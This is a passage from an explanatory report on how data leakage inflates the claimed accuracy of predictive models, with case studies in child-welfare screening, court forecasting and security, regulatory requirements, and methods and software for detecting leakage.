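Several of these conditions were present in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a logistic regression that uses administrative records to give each referred child a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that, if the county investigates, the child will be removed from home within two years. In the original version, a score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation,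 which only a supervisor could override.

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) reported two mistakes in their evaluation of this tool, which they had helped to develop. They had held out a random 30% of the records, so the same children, and siblings from the same referral, appeared in both the training and test sets. They had also chosen the model's 71 features using all the data before splitting it.

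They attribute most of the inflation to siblings, because children in the same referral usually have the same outcome. The overlap must have been extensive. If a referral involves two children and one is in the test set, the other has a 70% chance of being in the training set. With three children, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 91%.

For the corrected evaluation, they kept all records of a child or referral on one side of the split and selected features from the training set alone. A copy of the tool built this way had an AUC of 0.74. When set to flag the quarter of cases with the highest scores, it flagged 54% of the children who were later removed and 20% of those who weren't. In the years before the tool, 13% of the children whose cases the county investigated were removed within two years. At that rate, about 29% of the flagged children would be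 removed. Investigating the other 71% wouldn't necessarily be unjustified, since a family may need help even if the child stays at home.

The corrected figures still don't cover all the calls the tool has to score. The county can observe removals after an investigation only for the children it investigates, so Chouldechova and colleagues trained and tested their models on 46,503 of the 76,964 referral records. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the remaining 40%. This is known as the selective labels problem, and it also affects banks, which never learn whether the applicants they turn down would have repaid.

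Chouldechova and colleagues say that finding the mistakes earlier would not have changed whether or how the county used the tool. That is plausible, since the correction didn't change the model and the county had no competing tool to compare it with. But this is the developers' own judgement, and families and the public had received an overestimate of how well the tool worked.

### Forecasting court decisions

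The Princeton University list in the previous section includes a review of legal research on predicting court decisions. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* reports that this review, Medvedeva et al. (2023), found problems in 156 of 171 papers, or 91%. The problems were illegitimate features, temporal leakage, and training and test cases that weren't independent.

Illegitimate features are an obvious risk in predicting court decisions because the most convenient source of data is the published judgment. A court writes its judgment after reaching a decision, and its account of the facts may emphasise whatever supports that decision. A model trained on these accounts can do well without being able to forecast decisions, since the text doesn't exist when a lawyer has to advise a client whether to go to trial. Training on later cases creates a similar problem, because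 they may cite or apply the decision the model is supposed to predict.

The 91% doesn't show how large the inflation was, and some of the models may be useful for other purposes. For example, a program that works out the result from a finished judgment could help index a legal archive. The harm comes when someone reads its accuracy as the chance that it will correctly predict an undecided case. A defendant who is told that a model is right 90% of the time might accept a plea bargain they would otherwise refuse.

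### Detecting malware and intrusions

Even a small inflation in accuracy can matter a lot when positives are very rare, as they are in security software. Suppose a company's network logs a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches 95 of those. At an estimated specificity of 99.9%, it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the true specificity is 99%, it raises about 10,000. Accuracy is less than one percentage point lower than estimated, but the share of alarms that are real is about 1% instead of 9%. A team that can investigate 1,000 alarms a day will leave most of them uninvestigated, including most of the malicious events detected.

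The same Princeton list reports that Arp et al. (2022) found pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers on computer security. These included having no separate test set, preparing the training and test data together, and using illegitimate features. Kostas et al. (2023) found dependence between training and test data in four papers on computer networks. One attack can generate thousands of network packets, so splitting packets at random may put the same attack in both the training and test data. Later work on language models in security, such as *Chasing Shadows*, found similar problems.

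Ignoring dates is especially misleading in malware detection, because attackers keep changing their methods and a detector has to recognise malware written after it was trained. Missed attacks may also go unrecorded.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them to be appropriately accurate and to declare their accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 74*, urges providers to present this information clearly and without misleading statements.

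As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
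| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

An employer who buys a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never receive a declared accuracy figure under the Act if the tool's design stays much the same.

Requiring providers to declare a figure doesn't settle how they should measure it. Technical standards are supposed to help with such details, and the Act presumes that a system built to an officially published standard meets the corresponding requirements. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

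In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including those that use AI. It gives much more specific advice on test data in a draft guidance document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft warns that leakage makes a device's true performance uncertain, and recommends that companies applying to sell a device:

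- describe the controls that keep test data away from the development process
- explain why the test is a strong external validation, which generally means using data from different sites than those used in development
- show that the data represent the intended patients, including the severity of their disease
- process test data only in ways that match real use.

The draft also warns about shortcuts, such as a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas.

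The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, and a company can take another approach that satisfies the law. This guidance was also still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA has finalised narrower guidance for companies that want advance approval for planned changes to an AI device. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the previous version, from December 2024, recommended test data that are independent of the training and tuning data and generally come from several other sites.

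Even if such rules were binding, they would leave gaps. The FDA's draft guidance covers medical devices, so it doesn't apply to a county's child-welfare score or a company's intrusion detector. And testing at separate sites, as recommended in the draft, may not expose label leakage.

### Does the inflated figure always matter?

One objection is that accuracy isn't the same as benefit, so correcting the figure may not change what happens to anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point with a thought experiment they call the oracle test. Even a tool that predicted perfectly which children will be removed from home would not show whether removal is a good measure of abuse, why a child is at risk, or whether any help could prevent the removal.

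People may also ignore the score. In Allegheny County, supervisors overrode nearly a quarter of the "mandatory" investigations. If staff pay little attention to a model, its inflated accuracy does little harm, but the model can't do much good either.

A model that is weaker than claimed may still be better than what it replaces. Before the Allegheny tool, staff declined to investigate 52% of reports, and 53% of the children in those cases were reported again within two years. Reviews of the worst cases found many families about whom staff had dismissed several calls, each time for defensible reasons. A model with an AUC of 0.74 might well improve on those decisions.

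The best evidence for this argument comes from a field experiment on a similar tool. *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced children's later hospitalisations for conditions commonly associated with maltreatment. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the benefit didn't come from investigating more families. Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, but they were free to disregard it, so the result may not hold where a high score triggers an investigation automatically.

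The experiment measured the effect on children directly, so its conclusion doesn't depend on an estimate of the model's accuracy. Few tools have been tested this way. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) say that evidence on how predictive algorithms affect agencies' real-world practice remains limited. Vaithianathan helped develop the Allegheny tool, so this concern is not limited to the tool's critics.

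Without an experiment, the agency has to compare the model's accuracy with that of its staff, and inflated accuracy biases that comparison. Suppose doctors in the screening example have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The claimed figures make the model look better than the doctors on both measures, when it is worse on both. Even if the model is useful as a second opinion, a hospital that trusts the inflated figures might use it on its own.

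Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a rough idea of performance is often enough to decide whether to put a model into a product, and that deploying it on a small scale is a common way to check for leakage. Such a trial works well when the product's failures are easy to see and do little harm. In child protection, a trial puts families at risk, and many errors stay hidden no matter how long it runs.

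Understating accuracy also does harm. If the screening model had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, but a faulty evaluation put them at 0.80 and 0.85, the health service would reject it. The service would lose the net benefit of 92 in the earlier calculation, and 190 ill people whom the model could have found would go without a diagnosis from screening. This error can be as hard to notice as overstated accuracy, because nobody would link the missed diagnoses to a bad evaluation. Choosing the most pessimistic test available is therefore not a safeguard in itself. Leave-one-out cross-validation and spatial blocking can both make a good model look poor.

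Still, the two errors are unlikely to be equally common. A developer has a strong incentive to look for a mistake that lowered the score when a model fails a test, but much less reason to look for one that raised it when the model passes. The buyer usually can't look for that mistake.

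## How can inflated estimates be detected and prevented?

Inflation is easier to prevent than to detect afterwards, because many of its causes leave no trace in the data. A search can find copies of test cases, but *Data Leakage*, part of the documentation for the DataEval software toolkit, points out that no analysis of a dataset can show how often a developer consulted the test scores. It recommends limiting and budgeting access to the test set, and replacing the set periodically.

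### A procedure for prevention

Suppose three hospitals pool their scans of patients with a spot on the lung. Developers want a classifier that distinguishes cancers from harmless spots, and they take the labels from later biopsies and follow-up.

| Hospital | Patients | Scans | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cancer centre | 500 | 2,000 | 200 |
| B | 300 | 900 | 45 |
| C | 200 | 500 | 20 |

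1. The developers state the population of use and the moment of prediction: new patients at other hospitals, at the first scan that shows a spot, before a radiologist has read it. This rules out biopsy orders, later scans and any measuring marks that a radiologist has drawn on the image. They also fix the metric now, since changing it altered the ranking of models on 31% of Roth's datasets.
2. They split the data by what will be new in use, which here is both the patient and the hospital. Each hospital takes a turn as the test set, with one scan per patient. Anyone who also has scans at the test hospital is left out of the training data.
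3. With C as the test hospital, they use only A and B to scale the images, fill in missing smoking histories and choose features.
4. They fit each candidate model on A and validate it on B, then do the reverse. They keep the settings with the best average score and refit the model on both hospitals.
5. They test that model once on C, then repeat steps 3 to 5 with A and B as the test hospitals. If they change the method after seeing the scores, they need new test data.
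6. They report each hospital's result with a margin of error. If the model finds 16 of the 20 cancers at C, its sensitivity is 80%, give or take about 18 points. Counting all 50 scans of those 20 patients as independent would shrink the margin to 11 points without adding any patients.
7. They fit a final model on all three hospitals and send it, unchanged, to a fourth for testing.

This procedure is nested cross-validation with hospitals as the folds. Its estimate can be too pessimistic, because testing on hospital A leaves only 65 cancers for training, while the final model learns from 265. The procedure also depends on information that no program can supply, such as when a radiologist added the marks.

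### Checks on a finished model

Rerunning the evaluation with a different split takes little work. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, did this for 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies, using gene activity to predict three-year survival. The AUC was 0.717 when random folds mixed the studies and 0.682 when each study was held out in turn as the test set. A gap like this suggests that the model gains from records related to the test cases, although some of the gap may arise because predicting outcomes in a new study is harder, as in the dispute over grouped splits. The absence of a gap doesn't show that the estimate is sound, because a leaked feature can raise both scores equally, and a split can't keep related records together if the dataset doesn't identify them.

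Developers can also train a model on identity or metadata alone. In the lung example, a model given only the hospital's name would have an AUC of 0.68 on a random split, because hospital A has most of the cancers. If the full model scored 0.70 on the same split, it might have learned very little about lungs. A high score from metadata shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the full model uses it, so developers should also calculate the AUC within each hospital. A low score rules out only shortcuts in the metadata they have. DataEval gives the example of aiming marks that a display adds to images once an operator has found a target. A model could learn to look for the marks, and a metadata check would miss this if nobody had recorded which images had them.

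If a model relies heavily on one feature, the developers can retrain it without that feature and see how much the score drops. The size of the drop doesn't show whether the feature was legitimate, and a small drop isn't reassuring if other features carry the same information.

Korkmaz's software, a package for the programming language R, helps find such features by flagging any that alone predicts the outcome with an AUC of at least 0.95. In simulations with four kinds of planted fault, this scan caught one kind every time and never caught the other three, though one of those three carried no information in that test. Korkmaz also added a noisy copy of the outcome to the ovarian data, but the scan did not flag it because its AUC was only 0.77. A joint test of all the features raised a warning, but in simulations the same test also flagged clean datasets that contained a real signal.

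A near-duplicate search has to go beyond exact copies, but a loose similarity threshold also picks up records that merely look alike. Korkmaz found 21,435 near-duplicate pairs that the study-by-study split had separated. That would average about 21 near copies per sample, so most were probably just similar tumours. Korkmaz argues that duplicates don't inflate the study-by-study AUC, because samples from one study stay together. But each of these pairs spans two studies, so any true copies among them could inflate it.

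Comparing a complex model with a simple baseline, such as logistic regression on a few well-understood features, shows how much the complex model adds. A surprisingly large advantage is a reason to look for a fault, as it was in the civil war papers. The comparison won't expose a fault that helps both models equally, like the past diagnoses in the heart attack survey. Kapoor and Narayanan call for research into how predictable different outcomes are, so that readers can be sceptical of scores above the known limit.

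### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels can expose faults that the other checks miss, but only if the developer then reruns the whole pipeline. In the earlier simulation with 50 people and 5,000 random features, a researcher keeps the 100 features that best match the labels and then cross-validates. A nearest-neighbour classifier scores about 97%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

Suppose the researcher shuffles the labels and cross-validates on the same 100 features. Accuracy falls to about 50% because the features were chosen to match the original labels. Accuracy with the original labels therefore seems far above chance, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the signal is real.

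If the researcher instead shuffles the labels and then selects features again from all 5,000, the search finds 100 that happen to match the shuffled labels, and accuracy is again about 97%. Because the procedure scores this well on meaningless labels, the original result is not evidence of a signal.

By default, Korkmaz's package retrains the model each time it shuffles the labels. A faster option keeps the predictions fixed and shuffles only the labels used to score them. This option detects signal rather than leakage. In simulations, it gave a positive result for 84% of datasets that had a real signal and no leakage. Even retraining doesn't help if the developer selected the features before loading the data into the package, because those features stay the same in every run.

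Shuffling labels by patient exposes overlap, as in the earlier test for identity confounding, but shuffling them record by record hides it, because two copies of a record often get different labels. No kind of shuffling reveals an unrepresentative test set or a feature that was recorded too late. Shuffling breaks the link between a palliative care code and death just as it does for a legitimate symptom, so the score falls to chance either way.

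### Software that looks for leakage

Some programs check for leakage by analysing code without running it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes one for notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. The program checks for training data that overlap with test data, training and test data that are prepared together, and repeated testing on the same data. It gave warnings for 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks, and for 16.2% of the tutorials among them.

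*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025) describes an analysis that tracks which rows of the original data influence the training and test sets. It took less than a second for over 99% of notebooks, fast enough to run while someone is writing code. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) instead has a small language model answer prepared questions about the code. In the table, precision means positive predictive value and recall means sensitivity.

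| Tool and fault | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, all three faults | 94 hand-labelled notebooks | 97.6% | 67.8% |
| Urban and colleagues, overlap and joint preparation | 2,111 competition notebooks | 93% | Not measured |
| Samsonau, joint preparation | Hand-labelled notebooks | 65% | 100% |
| Samsonau, repeated testing | Hand-labelled notebooks | 80% | 18% |
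| Samsonau, overlap | Hand-labelled notebooks | No detections | 0% |

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* reports an accuracy of 92.9%, but a program that never gave a warning would have reached 79%, because most notebooks don't have most of the faults.

Of the 27 warnings given by Urban and colleagues' tool, 25 were correct, a precision of 93%, but precision doesn't measure how many faults a tool misses. The correct warnings came from 16 notebooks, less than 1% of the total. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* reported joint preparation alone in about 56% of the Kaggle competition notebooks it analysed. The two samples come from different sets of competitions, but the gap is so large that Urban and colleagues' tool may be missing many faults, or the other tool may be giving many false alarms.

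*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the analysis from *Data Leakage in Notebooks* into an extension for a popular code editor and adds suggested fixes. The team relied on the accuracy already reported for the analysis rather than measuring it again, and tried the extension on 31 files and with three students. When a developer has reused a test set, the suggested fix is a placeholder for loading new test data, and the developer still has to find that data.

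Software can also make these mistakes harder to commit. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) describes software that enforces the assess-once rule and blocks training on data it hasn't split. A developer can still get around these checks by selecting features before the split or by splitting the data again in a new session. Roth leaves it to a future study to measure whether the software reduces people's errors.

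All these programs have trouble finding faults that aren't visible in the code. They can't detect that two rows belong to siblings, or that a nurse entered a value after the diagnosis. Korkmaz likewise says the R package can't prove that leakage is absent.

Language models can also review whole studies. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models all flagged a published gesture-recognition study for not properly testing its classifier on new people. But results from one flawed study don't show how often the models would wrongly flag a sound one.

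Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how well a language model could spot four kinds of fault, including leakage, in research done by AI systems. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the resulting paper, and 74% when also given the code and logs. They recommend that journals require the code and logs for AI-generated research.

False alarms are another problem with automated audits. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a language model read scientific programs eight times each. With the better of two task descriptions, the model flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs in at least one reading, but also 36.0% of the correct ones. If one program in ten were faulty, only about 18% of the flagged programs would actually be faulty. The study covered programming errors in general, so the rates for leakage could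 differ.

### Do checklists help?

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. In their answers, researchers have to rule out each of three categories of leakage, from poor separation of training and test data to an unrepresentative test set. Kapoor and Narayanan say the sheets would have exposed the errors in all four flawed civil war papers, but they had already found those errors. A researcher who doesn't know that a dataset has leaked features could fill in the sheet confidently without noticing the problem.

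Another checklist, REFORMS, covers machine-learning research in any field. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether a study of such a model is likely to be biased. A reader can apply PROBAST+AI even if the model's developers never saw it, but only if the developers described their methods well enough.

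There is little evidence that checklists reduce leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan say that checklists have improved reporting in the few fields that adopted them, but better reporting doesn't necessarily mean better methods. Roth argues that REFORMS and PROBAST+AI failed to keep leaked results out of the depression treatment review described earlier. That review isn't a fair test of the checklists, because it appeared in 2025 and many of the studies it covered must predate them.

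Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers on a model info sheet without the code and data, and that wrong answers may give reviewers false assurance. Still, a specific wrong answer is easier to challenge than no answer. A researcher who has to write down when each feature became available may also notice a problem before submitting the paper.

### Testing on new cases

The strongest evidence comes from cases that the developers couldn't have used. There are several ways to get it:

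| Method | Main cost | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test set run by a third party | Collecting, guarding and replacing the cases | Whether the cases resemble those in use, and whether their features would be available in time |
| External validation on existing records | Data agreements, labelling and differences in file formats | Whether the features would be available in time, and whether the model works at further sites |
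| Silent prospective test, in which the model runs on new patients but staff don't see its output | Connecting the model to live systems and waiting for outcomes | Whether the predictions would help anyone |
| Randomised trial, in which chance decides whose predictions staff see | Recruitment, supervision and often years of follow-up | Whether the benefit would carry over to other sites or later versions of the model |

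A secret test set prevents developers from using its cases to prepare data or choose features. Once the set exists, evaluating each new participant takes little extra work, so it suits competitions. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this arrangement where possible, but warn that it can lead researchers to focus on one accuracy measure and neglect everything else. A secret test set offers little protection against label leakage if the organiser took its cases from the same finished records as the training data.

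External validation on existing records also does not rule out leakage from information entered after the time of prediction, such as billing codes. A silent prospective test does, because the model makes its predictions before that information is entered. Staff do not see the predictions, so they cannot act on them and change the outcomes. A randomised trial measures whether patients benefit, but it is too expensive to repeat for every model update.

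A common objection to external validation is that a single outside site is a small and arbitrary sample. Developers often choose a site because they know someone there or because its data are easy to obtain. In Korkmaz's ovarian cancer results, the AUC averaged 0.682 across the 14 held-out studies, with a standard deviation of 0.079, so a developer who validated on only one of them could easily have reported 0.60 or 0.76.

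Some of that spread is chance. In a study of 125 patients, the median size, the AUC would have a standard error of about 0.05 if half the patients had died. That leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 for real differences between studies. If s is the standard error within each site, τ is the standard deviation of the true AUC between sites, and k is the number of sites, the standard error of the average is

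√((τ² + s²) / k).

Testing 1,000 patients at one site gives a standard error of about 0.063, while testing 125 at each of eight sites gives about 0.028. More patients at one site would reduce only s, the error from sampling patients, so the standard error could never fall below 0.06. The eight-site figure assumes that the sites were chosen at random, but hospitals that agree to share data may be better equipped than the rest.

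A test at one hospital can't establish that a model works in hospitals generally, but a clear failure there refutes the claim that it works everywhere. This limit doesn't matter to a hospital that wants to use the model only on its own patients, but that hospital does need a large enough silent test on them, whatever the model scores elsewhere.
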